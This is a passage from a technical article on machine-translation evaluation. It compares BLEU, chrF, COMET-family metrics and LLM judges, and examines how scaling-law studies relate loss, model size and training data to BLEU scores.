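The learned metrics scored fluent Russian higher than a correct translation into Kazakh. A person who asked for Kazakh would notice the wrong language at once. BLEU would also have given the Russian a low score against a proper Kazakh reference, since few of the words would match.

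A second selection method took the three best candidates and kept the one most similar to the other two according to COMET. It still left 87 documents flagged, because when several candidates are in the same wrong language, their similarity to each other counts in their favour.

Kanojia and colleagues solved the problem with a penalty. They expressed each candidate's MetricX score as z, the number of standard deviations by which it was better than the average candidate for that document. If the identifier reported the wrong language with confidence p, the program used

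$$z - 3p$$

A confidence of 0.9 therefore lowered a candidate's score by 2.7 standard deviations. The penalty left no flagged documents, but it also lowered the scores of some correct Indonesian translations. The average MetricX score barely changed, so for most of the flagged documents, a candidate in the right language had scored only slightly below the top one.

The pseudo-references weren't always good translations, even when they were in the right language. Human raters later scored them alongside the contest entries. The pseudo-references came within two ESA points of the strongest systems when the program had chosen a translation by a leading general model, but fell 14 to 17 points below them when it had chosen one by an open model specialised in translation. Kanojia and colleagues had warned that developers may have tuned candidate systems on the same families of metrics used to judge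 them. That would explain the pattern, but they didn't test whether it did.

Even without tuning, these metrics are unreliable for choosing among good translations. On human ratings from 2025, MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors, gave the better score to the translation that people preferred in only 56–58% of pairs. Across the full set of candidates for 2026, their scores agreed closely, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones.

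The finished pseudo-references nevertheless worked well with chrF, a string-based metric. On 1,363 segments that also had a human reference, chrF ranked 30 systems about equally well with either kind of reference. Kendall's τ with the human ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human references. One exception in the wider results was GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the pseudo-references. It had the highest chrF score against them but came eighth in the human ratings. A system's resemblance to references it wrote would raise its BLEU score too.

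### Where BLEU stood in 2026

The 2026 test of metrics used a different kind of reference, either a machine translation that people had corrected or a text that a program had selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). The measure for single segments also changed, to *pairwise difference Pearson*, which DiIanni and Deutsch proposed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025). For pairs of translations of the same segment, it takes the difference between the metric's scores and the difference between the human raters' scores, then correlates the two over the whole test set. A metric must therefore predict which translation is better and by how much.

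*Hy-MT3* reprints some of the official results, averaged over the eight language pairs that WMT gave priority:

| Metric | Single segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The reprinted table includes spBLEU but not ordinary BLEU. In the previous contests, spBLEU had a slightly higher overall average than ordinary BLEU (0.593 against 0.589 in 2024, and 0.668 against 0.657 in 2025), so ordinary BLEU probably did a little worse in 2026 too.

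As in 2025, string-based metrics ranked whole systems more accurately than COMET-22. On single segments, COMET-22 was again ahead of spBLEU, but only by 0.044. spBLEU's system-level agreement rose from 0.784 to 0.885, but the languages, systems and references all changed, so the rise doesn't show that the metric improved. References based on machine translations may also favour string-based metrics, because the systems' outputs are likely to share more wording with those references.

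The strongest LLM judges now lead on both whole systems and segments, although LLM judges did poorly on segments in 2025. The change of measure may have helped, because a tie no longer counts as simply right or wrong. Results still depend on the model and instructions. A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.884 on whole systems, almost the same as spBLEU, but only 0.510 on segments.

BLEU still takes much less compute to run than a large language model, but the models that evaluate translations well are getting smaller. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score a translation, mark its errors and correct it in a single pass. At the system level, the models' scores agreed with human judgements more closely than those of traditional neural metrics did. WMT's organisers seem to have reached a similar conclusion in 2026,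 since the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives their results the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

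## Why do scaling studies use BLEU?

Few researchers who run scaling studies explain why they chose BLEU. Those who do mostly say either that the loss doesn't show how well a model translates or that earlier papers on the same test sets reported BLEU. Readers have to infer other likely reasons, such as low cost, from what the studies do.

### Why not just report the loss?

In *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021) wrote that a predicted loss gives little information about translation quality, and that people can interpret BLEU more easily as a measure of adequacy, fidelity and fluency. They trained small models, with 393,000 to 56 million parameters, to translate Russian, German and Chinese into English, and found that the loss fell predictably as they added data and parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani,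 Firat and colleagues (2021) note that researchers usually judge language models by how well they fit a text, but judge translation systems by comparing their output with a reference.

Losses are also hard to compare between models with different tokenisers, because loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose one model treats "friday" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.08. Another model splits the word into "fri" and "day" and gives them probabilities of 1/8 and 1. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the second model's average loss per token is 1.04. The vocabulary also affects how loss relates to BLEU. When Gordon and colleagues reanalysed a set of Japanese–English models, models with the same loss had different BLEU scores depending on how the text had been split.

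Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves the tokeniser problem. In the example, both models then have a loss of 0.35 per character. A harder problem is that some systems don't supply usable probabilities. A commercial translation service may return only text, which is all that BLEU requires from a system.

A weaker argument for using BLEU is that it is easy to interpret. Researchers have long experience with it, but a score of 30 indicates different levels of translation quality for different languages and test sets.

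### Early learning curves

Researchers plotted translation scores against the amount of training data long before anyone spoke of scaling laws for language models. In *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008) started with 1.26 million Spanish–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They drew ten random samples at each of 20 sizes, from 5% of the corpus upwards, and built a statistical system from each sample. The 200 systems each translated the same 2,000 sentences, producing 400,000 translations, far too many for people to rate.

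Turchi and colleagues scored their systems with NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight, because they had found it correlated highly with other metrics on this corpus. As the training data grew, the score rose quickly at first, then more and more slowly, to about 7.5. It reached about 11 when the systems translated sentences from their own training data, and the reference scored about 15 against itself. The team concluded that more data of the same kind was unlikely to close the gap. But part of the gap comes from the metric, since a second human translator would also word things differently from the reference and score below 15.

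In later work, Turchi (2012), in *Learning to Translate*, found that performance improved by a constant amount each time the data doubled, across several language pairs and systems. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, describe this as a fixed gain in BLEU and cite the 2008 study, although its curves show NIST scores. They then drew BLEU curves for English–Spanish systems of both kinds, statistical and neural, trained on eleven amounts of data from 0.4 to 385.7 million English words:

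| Share of the training data | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 1/16 | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| All | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The statistical system gained an average of 1.4 BLEU points per doubling of the data up to 1/16 of the full set and 0.9 points per doubling after that, so the rule of a fixed gain is roughly right for that system. The neural system gained 4.0 points per doubling over the first range and 1.4 over the second. Gordon and colleagues cite this study as evidence that neural systems also gain a roughly fixed amount per doubling, but that could be true only in the second range.

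Koehn and Knowles used BLEU to compare neural and statistical machine translation, two very different technologies, on one graph. BLEU is less reliable for comparing different technologies than for tracking one, so the shape of each curve is better established than the point where they cross, at about 15 million words of training data.

Their paper also shows why a graded score is useful. It includes the neural systems' Spanish translations of the headline "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". The table below scores five of them by BLEU and by *exact match*, which gives credit only for an output identical to the reference. The last translation serves as the reference here, and the scores ignore capitals and the final full stop.

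| Share of the data | Meaning of the Spanish output | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination | 0 | 0 |
| 1/512 | List of a strategy to fight against the election of leaves of Ohio | 0 | 0 |
| 1/128 | A Republican strategy for the elimination of Obama's re-election | 0 | 46.9 |
| 1/64 | Syrian strategy to counter Obama's re-election | 0 | 33.8 |
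| 1/32 or more | A Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election | 100 | 100 |

Exact match shows no progress until the translation matches the reference word for word. Even good translations seldom do, so the metric would be nearly useless on a real test set. BLEU gives credit to the two flawed but recognisable versions, but not to the second output, even though it contains the Spanish for "a strategy".

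### GPT-3's translation curves

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a general language model, on text that was 93% English by word count. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on many tasks. It scored free-form answers with BLEU, exact match or a word-overlap score, "depending on what is standard for the dataset", which for translation was BLEU.

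The models translated between English and French, German and Romanian, in both directions. They did so in three settings: with only a description of the task, with one example translation in the prompt, and with 64 examples. Eight models, six directions and three settings make 144 BLEU scores. These are the scores of seven of the models for Romanian to English:

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
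|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 350 million | 2.7 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.2 | 26.3 | 29.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 16.3 | 30.6 | 33.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.3 | 33.2 | 34.8 |
| 13 billion | 20.2 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| 175 billion | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |

The two right-hand columns show the smooth upward trend that the paper describes for all language pairs and all three settings. Without examples, however, the score halves between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the English–German score falls at the same point, from 12.9 to 8.7. The 6.7-billion model may have translated worse or failed more often to recognise that it should translate, and BLEU gives a low score in both cases.

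The developers wanted to compare GPT-3 with earlier *unsupervised* systems, which learn to translate without paired texts, so they tokenised its output the same way as XLM, one of those systems. With 64 examples, the largest model beat the best earlier unsupervised scores by 4.3 to 6.4 points when translating into English. When translating out of English, it trailed them by 0.1 points for German, 4.9 for French and 14.2 for Romanian. The developers acknowledged that the comparison wasn't strictly fair, because GPT-3 had seen a few paired examples. GPT-3 also scored 39.2 for French to English, above the 35.0 that was the best result they could find for a system trained on paired texts. They doubted that this was the state of the art, since they didn't know the translation literature well.

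Following the custom of reporting BLEU thus allowed GPT-3 to be compared with other systems, but its scores can't always be compared directly with those in other papers. The developers also published SacreBLEU scores, which put Romanian to English at 41.3 instead of 39.5. The signature shows that they used SacreBLEU's "intl" tokeniser instead of the default 13a, so a later study using the default settings would need to rescore the translations for a fair comparison.

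### What recent studies report

Some researchers had already moved away from BLEU by 2023. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, varying how much of the training data came from each language pair. They fitted their scaling laws to the loss and checked their findings with chrF and BLEURT, a learned metric from Google. Four of the five authors had also worked on the 2021 study by Ghorbani and colleagues, which relied on BLEU but also reported BLEURT.

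More recent work often starts from a pretrained open language model. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, finetuned models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, varying the amount of translation data and the number of languages. The thesis describes two metrics for translation quality, BLEU and COMET.

In *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemma 3 models to 46 languages. They continued pretraining on up to about 3 billion tokens per language, then finetuned the models on up to 264,000 sentence pairs. They report spBLEU and COMET-22 on one test set, and xCOMET and COMETKiwi on another, which they scored without references. Their main scaling graphs show COMET, and the BLEU versions are in supplementary figures.

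| Study | What increased | String-based metrics | Learned metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchi and colleagues, 2008 | Training data | NIST | None |
| Koehn and Knowles, 2017 | Training data | BLEU | None |
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020 | Model size | BLEU | None |
| Gordon and colleagues, 2021 | Data and model size | BLEU | None |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021 | Model size | BLEU | BLEURT |
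| Fernandes and colleagues, 2023 | Model size | chrF | BLEURT |
| Stap, 2025 | Finetuning data, model size, languages | BLEU | COMET |
| Shang and colleagues, 2026 | Data and model size | spBLEU | COMET-22, xCOMET, COMETKiwi |

Across these eight studies, BLEU has gone from being the only measure of translation quality to one of several, and in the most recent study it is no longer the main one. Eight studies can't represent the whole field.

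The choice between BLEU and COMET affects what a scaling curve looks like. Shang and colleagues tested the original Gemma 3 models, before any adaptation, with eight example translations in the prompt. These are the average scores for translation out of English, with COMET-22 multiplied by 100:

| Parameters | spBLEU | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 4.7 | 53.5 |
| 1 billion | 19.9 | 76.9 |
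| 4 billion | 31.9 | 86.2 |
| 12 billion | 38.3 | 88.7 |

spBLEU and COMET-22 rank the models in the same order, but the step from 4 to 12 billion parameters accounts for 19% of the total rise in spBLEU and only 7% of the rise in COMET-22. A reader of the COMET-22 curve would therefore conclude that larger models had much less left to gain than the spBLEU curve suggests. Neither metric measures quality directly, so we can't tell from these scores alone which conclusion is right.

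spBLEU and COMET-22 can rank unrelated systems differently. On translation out of English, NLLB's largest model had a higher spBLEU score than TranslateGemma-12B, a translation model from Google (38.1 against 31.1), but a lower COMET-22 score (87.9 against 89.1). Google Translate and GPT-5 had the same COMET-22 score, 89.9, although Google Translate scored 4.5 points higher on spBLEU.

spBLEU is outside the COMET family of metrics, so reporting it also gave the study a partly independent check. To build their finetuning data, Shang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 write several translations of each sentence and kept the one that xCOMET and COMETKiwi rated best. They then evaluated the finished models with the same two metrics, a practice Lavie and colleagues advise against. Their 12-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.06 and 0.05 points on those metrics, but was 1.2 points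 behind on spBLEU and 0.2 points behind on COMET-22, another COMET-family metric. The gaps are small and the test texts differ, so this doesn't prove that the selection inflated the scores.

### Would chrF do as well?

Most of BLEU's practical advantages come from comparing strings of text, and chrF does that too. The studies seldom state these advantages as reasons for choosing BLEU, but they fit the way researchers use it:

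| Likely reason for using BLEU | Does it apply to chrF? |
|---|---|
| It costs almost nothing to run on every model | Yes |
| The same text and settings always give the same score | Yes |
| It doesn't need human ratings in the target language | Yes, and chrF doesn't need a word tokeniser either |
| It gives partial credit | Yes, even within a word |
| Developers rarely train systems to maximise it | Yes |
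| Earlier papers report it | Seldom |

BLEU takes far less time than human evaluation, which is a strong argument for using it. Shang and colleagues used spBLEU to score translations into and out of both English and Chinese, on a test set with 1,012 sentences per language. That makes roughly 180,000 translations for each model. At 54 seconds per translation, the average in WMT's contrastive ESA trial, people would need about 2,700 hours to rate one model's output. Researchers may also want scores for many *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training.

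The computing that learned metrics require is a weaker argument against using them. Any metric that scores output requires the model to translate the test set first, and with a large model, translation takes far more computing than BLEU does. Shang and colleagues ran versions of xCOMET and COMETKiwi with 10 billion parameters each, almost as large as the biggest model they trained.

Learned metrics can be repeatable too. If a researcher names the exact version of COMET, as Shang and colleagues did, others can download it and get practically the same scores. Scores from an LLM judge that a company runs on its own servers are harder to repeat, because the company can change or withdraw the judge. If that happened, a scaling curve extended two years later would mix scores from two different judges.

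The lack of human ratings for many languages is a better reason to avoid relying on learned metrics alone. WMT's direct assessment scores cover far fewer language pairs than a study of 46 languages. chrF has an advantage over BLEU here because ordinary BLEU needs a special tokeniser for Khmer, Lao, Thai and Burmese, all among the 46, as it does for Chinese and Japanese. chrF also agreed with human ratings slightly better than BLEU did in WMT's 2024 and 2025 tests.

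Another possible objection to replacing BLEU, raised by Gordon and colleagues, is that scores from better evaluation methods might change less predictably with scale. Fernandes and colleagues partly answer this, since their findings held for chrF and BLEURT as well as for loss. However, they studied only English paired with German, French and Chinese, all with plenty of training data.

Comparison with earlier work is the one reason that favours BLEU over chrF. It rests on habit, but the habit is useful because most of the papers that Marie and colleagues examined reported only BLEU. A new study can't be compared with those papers without BLEU, and even with it the comparison is sound only if the test set and text processing match. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this dependence on old scores by releasing the translations from all their models, which anyone can now score with chrF, COMET or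 a metric that didn't exist in 2021.

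## How does BLEU change with loss, model size and training data?

Among similar models tested on the same text, BLEU usually rises as loss falls. Researchers have fitted formulas to this relationship to forecast a large model's BLEU score from smaller models. The formulas predict loss well, but predicting BLEU from loss is less reliable. In some experiments, loss kept falling while BLEU levelled off or dropped.

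### A toy model of BLEU

Suppose that each token of the output matches the reference with probability p, whether or not its neighbours match. A 2-gram then matches with probability p², a 3-gram with p³ and a 4-gram with p⁴. If the output is long enough to avoid the brevity penalty, BLEU is about

$$(p \cdot p^2 \cdot p^3 \cdot p^4)^{1/4} = p^{2.5}$$

A 1% rise in p therefore raises BLEU by about 2.5%, and equal steps in p bring growing gains:

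| p | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.7 |
| 0.6 | 27.9 |
| 0.7 | 41.0 |
| 0.8 | 57.2 |
| 0.9 | 76.8 |

Real matches aren't independent. The speech translation system whose precisions appeared earlier gives a sense of the error:

| n | Actual precision | Toy model with p = 0.596 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.126 |
| Geometric mean | 0.209 | 0.274 |

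The toy model overestimates the score because a single word can match anywhere in the sentence. An output that contains "the" gets credit even if the word is in the wrong place, but "the" and the word next to it rarely match as a pair by chance. The 2-gram precision is therefore only 46% of the single-word precision, while the toy model predicts 60%. But the 4-gram precision is 63% of the 3-gram precision, because an output that matches the reference for three words in a row tends to match the fourth. The toy model also ignores clipping and the brevity penalty, and it gives a rare name the same chance of matching as a comma.

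### From loss to BLEU

The loss L gives a rough value for p. The quantity $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. For a loss of 1.39, for example, it is 1/4. Gordon and colleagues interpret this number as the share of single words that would match if the model wrote its translation by drawing each token at random from its own probabilities. Putting it into the toy model gives

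$$\text{BLEU} \approx 100\, e^{-2.5L}$$

Translation systems don't draw words at random, however. They normally use *beam search*, which keeps several partial translations at each step and outputs the one it finds with the highest overall probability. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.6 would then usually write it, so real outputs match more often than $e^{-L}$ suggests. Gordon and colleagues offered the argument only as intuition, and noted that the relation between loss and the longer n-grams is unclear. They kept the exponential shape and fitted both constants to their data:

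$$\text{BLEU} \approx C e^{-kL}$$

Their training data combined WMT's 2017 material with film and television subtitles, 28 to 51 million sentence pairs for each of three languages paired with English. They trained models of six sizes on random subsets, starting from about 0.1% of the data, and measured loss and BLEU on held-out news and subtitles. For loss, they used a formula that Kaplan and others had proposed for language models in 2020:

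$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_C}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_C}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary, and D is the amount of training data. The other four symbols are constants fitted separately for each language pair. If data is plentiful, the second term vanishes and the loss depends only on model size. Doubling the parameters then lowers the loss by 7–9%, given the fitted $\alpha_N$ values of 0.11 to 0.13. If the model is large enough for its data, the loss depends only on D, and doubling the data lowers it by 22–26%, given $\alpha_D$ values of 0.35 to 0.43.

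These exponents were stable enough to be useful for forecasting. When Gordon and colleagues refitted the formula using only models trained on small subsets, capped at between 3% and 13% of the full data, neither exponent changed by more than 0.026.

The relationship between loss and BLEU was less uniform. Each language pair needed its own constants, and changing the tokenization changed C but apparently not k. The points scattered widely around the curve below about 15 BLEU. The loss formula also failed for models trained on less than 5 MB of text, or about 40,000 sentence pairs. Their loss levelled off at about 7.8 however little data they had, which is higher than the loss of about 7 from predicting words by their frequency alone. About half of the 30,000 tokens in these models' vocabulary never appeared in their training data. The formula worked again with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens.

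For languages with little data, the two formulas combine into one for BLEU as a function of data alone:

$$\text{BLEU}(D) = C \exp\left(-\frac{K}{D^{\alpha_D}}\right)$$

The constant K combines k and $D_C$. (The paper prints this equation without the minus sign, but its other two equations require one.) BLEU plotted against the logarithm of D forms an S-shaped curve, so each doubling of D adds a roughly fixed amount of BLEU only in the middle of the curve. This roughly matches Koehn and Knowles's neural system, whose gains per doubling shrank as the data grew.

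Gordon and colleagues used the combined formula to estimate the cost of raising BLEU. They had fewer than 50,000 sentence pairs each for Tagalog–English and Swahili–English. At 10 cents a word, they projected that about $60,000 of new translations would roughly double either set and add 10 to 15 BLEU points. The data behind this projection were noisy, and they advised buying translations in batches and revising the forecast after each one.

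### What a floor does to the curve

In the formula from Gordon and colleagues, loss falls towards zero as models and data grow, whereas in most other scaling laws it falls towards a floor above zero. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that BLEU = 150e<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the loss, that the floor is 1.2, and that the smallest model's loss is 0.8 above the floor. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in model size halves that gap.

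| Relative size | Loss | BLEU | Forecast from the first two models, assuming no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20.3 | |
| 10 | 1.6 | 30.3 | |
| 100 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 40.9 | 53.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.2 | 45.2 | 150 |

The BLEU gains shrink from 10.0 points to 6.7 and then 3.9, and no model of this kind can score above 45.2. The loss falls by a fifth between the two smallest models. A forecast made from those two alone, assuming that every further tenfold increase cuts the loss by another fifth, is 4.7 points too high for the third model and 13.0 too high for the fourth. In the limit it reaches 150, which isn't a possible BLEU score. A constant above 100 isn't a problem within the range of the data, but it is a reason not to use the formula far outside that range.

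Ghorbani and colleagues did find a floor. They suspect that Gordon and colleagues' models were too small to reveal one.

### Encoder and decoder

The models in both 2021 studies have two parts. The *encoder* reads the source sentence, and the *decoder* writes the translation one token at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues asked whether it matters which part grows. They trained about 200 models, with 80 million to 4 billion parameters, to translate German and Chinese to and from English. The English–German training set had about 2.2 billion sentence pairs, so the models were unlikely to run short of data. In one series they increased the encoder from 2 to 64 layers and kept the decoder at six, in another they increased the decoder and kept the encoder at six, and in a third they increased both together.

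A formula based on the total number of parameters explained 97% of the variation in loss on one English–German test set but only 79% on another. A formula with a separate term for each part explained 99.4% on both:

$$L(N_e, N_d) = \alpha\, N_e^{-p_e} N_d^{-p_d} + L_\infty$$

$N_e$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, and $L_\infty$ is the floor on the loss. If the encoder and decoder grow in proportion, the formula reduces to a single power law in the total number of parameters, plus $L_\infty$. Fernandes and colleagues later scaled their multilingual models in proportion like this.

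The formula was fitted only to models in which one part had six layers, but it also predicted the loss of models in which both parts grew, up to about 3 billion parameters. Its largest error on the same two test sets was 0.008. With the toy model's exponent of 2.5, an error of that size would change a BLEU forecast by only 2%, or 0.6 points for a system that scores 30.

A bigger problem is that loss doesn't fully determine BLEU. $p_d$ was larger than $p_e$ on every test set, so adding parameters to the decoder lowered the loss more than adding them to the encoder. But among models with the same loss, those with enlarged encoders had higher BLEU scores. A developer who minimised loss would therefore put more parameters in the decoder than one who maximised BLEU might. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't explain why the BLEU scores differed. They had tuned the beam search for a model with six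 encoder layers and six decoder layers and used the same settings for all the others, which may have suited some models better than others.

### Who wrote the test sentences first?

The relationship between loss and BLEU also depended on how people had made the test set. For English to German, there are two ways to get pairs of sentences:

- In a *source-original* set, someone wrote the English sentence and a translator produced the German reference.
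- In a *target-original* set, someone wrote the German sentence, which serves as the reference, and a translator produced the English version that the system sees.

On target-original sets, lower loss came with higher BLEU throughout, and a power law described the relationship for all but the weaker models:

$$\text{BLEU} = c\, L^{-p}$$

Over a narrow range of loss, this power law is hard to tell apart from the exponential that Gordon and colleagues fitted. If BLEU is 30 at a loss of 1.0 and 40 at a loss of 0.8, an exponential through both points gives 34.6 at a loss of 0.9, and a power law gives 34.4. At a loss of 0.5, they give 61.6 and 73.3, so two teams could each report an excellent fit and still differ by about 12 points in their predictions for a much better model.

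No such formula worked on source-original sets. Larger models reached lower losses, but their BLEU scores began to fall beyond a certain size. Overtraining didn't explain this, because the large models had lower BLEU scores than the smaller ones throughout training.

Loss also differed between the two kinds of test set. Ghorbani and colleagues estimated that a model 2.5 times the size of their six-layer baseline would come within 0.05 of the loss floor on every source-original set, but that it would have to be 11 times the size of the baseline to do so on the target-original sets. They suggest that translated text is simpler and less varied than text that people write freely, so a modest model can learn to predict it. The exponent in a scaling law for translation therefore depends partly on the test set. In language modelling, Kaplan and others had found that changing the test set shifted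 the loss curve but left the exponent much the same.

Ghorbani and colleagues rescored the translations with BLEURT to check whether the decline was specific to BLEU, and the curves had the same shape. This makes it less likely that BLEU's reliance on exact word matches caused the decline. But BLEURT also compares the output with the reference, so the test can't rule out a problem with the references. Freitag and colleagues showed that scoring against a reference that follows the source closely can penalise more natural German. A shift towards natural wording doesn't fully explain the decline, however, because the large models gave those references a higher probability than the small models did. Without human ratings of the outputs, the cause remains uncertain.

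The uncertainty matters in practice because people usually need translations of text originally written in the source language, while the dependable formula applies to the less common case where the source text is itself a translation.

How loss changes with model size also depends on where the training text comes from. Ghorbani and colleagues had a model with 380 million parameters translate German web pages into English, then trained new English–German systems on the pairs. Test loss stopped improving at about 400 million parameters and got worse in larger models, even though those models fitted the training data better. The team suspects that a model can't learn much from synthetic text once it is larger than the model that produced the text, but did not test this.

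### More pretraining data

The models in those two studies learned only from translated sentence pairs, so the studies can't show how much pretraining on general text improves later translations. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, using versions of T5, Google's encoder-decoder language model, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

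They pretrained the models on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or in English mixed with one of the others. Most runs covered about 131 billion tokens and never repeated a text. At intervals they took a checkpoint, finetuned it to translate from English, and recorded the scores. They used the full WMT training sets as well as small samples from them:

| Translation task | Small sample | Larger sample | Full set |
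|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 6 million tokens | 31 million | 3 billion |
| English to French | 42 million | 210 million | 21 billion |
| English to Romanian | 625,000 | 3 million | 312 million |

They proposed this law for BLEU, where D is the number of pretraining tokens:

$$f(D) = \left(\log(A \cdot D^{\alpha})\right)^{\beta} = (\log A + \alpha \log D)^{\beta}$$

BLEU gains a fixed amount each time the pretraining data doubles if β is 1, and gains less with each doubling if β is below 1. For a model pretrained on equal parts of English and German and finetuned on the smallest German sample, the fitted constants are log A = −180.75, α = 9.00 and β = 0.75. With natural logarithms, they give 11.7 BLEU after 10 billion pretraining tokens and 18.0 after 100 billion, a rise of more than half. The constants for the full German set imply a rise of only about 6% over the same range. Additional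 pretraining therefore helped much more when there were few translated sentences for finetuning.

The law has no upper bound, although BLEU can't exceed 100. With these constants it would pass 100 only after about 10<sup>31</sup> tokens, so this doesn't matter in practice. A more realistic problem is that BLEU may level off far below 100, as in the invented example, while the formula keeps rising. The formula gives 23.7 for a trillion tokens, even if the model's BLEU has already levelled off at 20, because it doesn't include such a limit.

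### How good was the fit?

Isik and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to the four checkpoints with the least pretraining, then tested the formula on the later ones. A formula with three adjustable constants will almost always pass close to four points on a smooth curve, so only the later checkpoints provide meaningful evidence.

When the pretraining text contained both languages in equal amounts, the forecasts followed the later scores well. The largest reported error was 0.061, measured in *Huber loss* on the logarithms of the scores rather than in BLEU points. Huber loss is a measure of error that limits the influence of outliers. A forecast of 27 for a true score of 30 adds about 0.0055. If the reported figure is a sum over checkpoints, as in the fitting procedure, 0.061 could mean eleven errors of that size or a single forecast that was wrong by a factor of nearly two. Readers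 can judge the error in BLEU points only from the graphs.

The individual constants mean little because very different combinations of the three can produce almost the same curve. As a result, α ranged from 0.00003 to 380 trillion across the tasks. The formula also fitted several tests of reading and reasoning, so it is a convenient description of slow growth, but we can't learn anything specific about translation from it.

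The study is more informative about data than about model size. All of its curves have pretraining tokens on the horizontal axis, and the smaller T5 was used mainly to confirm the results from the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to fit a scaling law for parameter count.

### When loss falls and BLEU doesn't rise

The law failed for some of the models that translated into French. After pretraining on English alone and finetuning on 42 or 210 million tokens, BLEU rose at first as the law predicted. Past a certain amount of pretraining it fluctuated and sometimes fell. Yet the loss on the translation task kept falling smoothly, following its own law:

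$$L(D) = E + \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}}$$

Isik and colleagues attribute the failure to poor *alignment* between the pretraining text and the task. They score alignment from the shares of the source language, $P_s$, and the target language, $P_t$, in the pretraining text:

$$P_s P_t + 0.7\, P_s + 0.8\, P_t$$

An equal mixture of English and French scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1 for English-to-French translation. The target language gets slightly more weight, which fits the experimental results. Pretraining on French or German alone worked almost as well as the equal mixture, and much better than English alone. The models have to produce text in the target language, so pretraining on it may help more.

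| Pretraining text | Alignment with English to French | BLEU as pretraining continued |
|---|---|---|
| English and French equally | 1.0 | Followed the law |
| French | 0.8 | Followed the law |
| English | 0.7 | Broke away from it |
| German | 0 | Broke away from it |
| Romanian | 0 | Broke away from it |

The alignment score separates the successes from the failures for French but not for German. Models pretrained only on French or only on Romanian have an alignment of 0 with English-to-German translation, but their BLEU scores still followed the law. Low alignment may be necessary for the law to fail, but it isn't sufficient, and the study doesn't explain why French was different.

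The French results are a counterexample to the exponential relationship between loss and BLEU that Gordon and colleagues proposed. Some models had higher loss and higher BLEU than others for French, although for German, models with lower loss had higher BLEU regardless of their pretraining data.

Isik and colleagues used their results to propose a procedure for developers, who would finetune a few early checkpoints, try to fit the law to the scores, and stop pretraining on that text if the fit is poor or the forecast is too low. The French runs show a weakness in this procedure. Their first scores did fit the law, so a developer would have received a favourable forecast and discovered the problem only after more pretraining. The procedure does have developers stop if later scores break from the law, but by then the forecast, whose main purpose is to predict those scores, has already failed.

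### Is BLEU to blame?

Two results suggest that BLEU wasn't the main cause of the falling scores in the French runs. First, the brevity penalty was 1 in all the experiments, so the scores fell because fewer n-grams matched, not because the outputs were too short overall. Second, Isik and colleagues found the same fluctuations and declines with COMET, which can give credit for a synonym. If the models had merely begun to paraphrase, BLEU should have fallen while COMET held steady or rose.

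The most likely explanation is therefore that some translations really did get worse while the loss improved. This can happen because the loss doesn't reflect errors that follow from a model's own earlier mistakes. Random variation between finetuning runs may explain some of the fluctuation, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the smaller T5 also deviated from the law on the same task after the same English pretraining.

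COMET isn't fully independent of BLEU because both use the same references, and no people rated the translations. Still, the two metrics together give stronger evidence of a real decline than BLEU alone. This evidence also supports Isik and colleagues' main recommendation to choose pretraining data by translation scores rather than loss.

### Forecasts since 2025

Some recent work skips the loss and predicts BLEU directly from the computation spent on training. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, multiplied two terms that each rise towards 1, one for computation and one for the length of the prompt:

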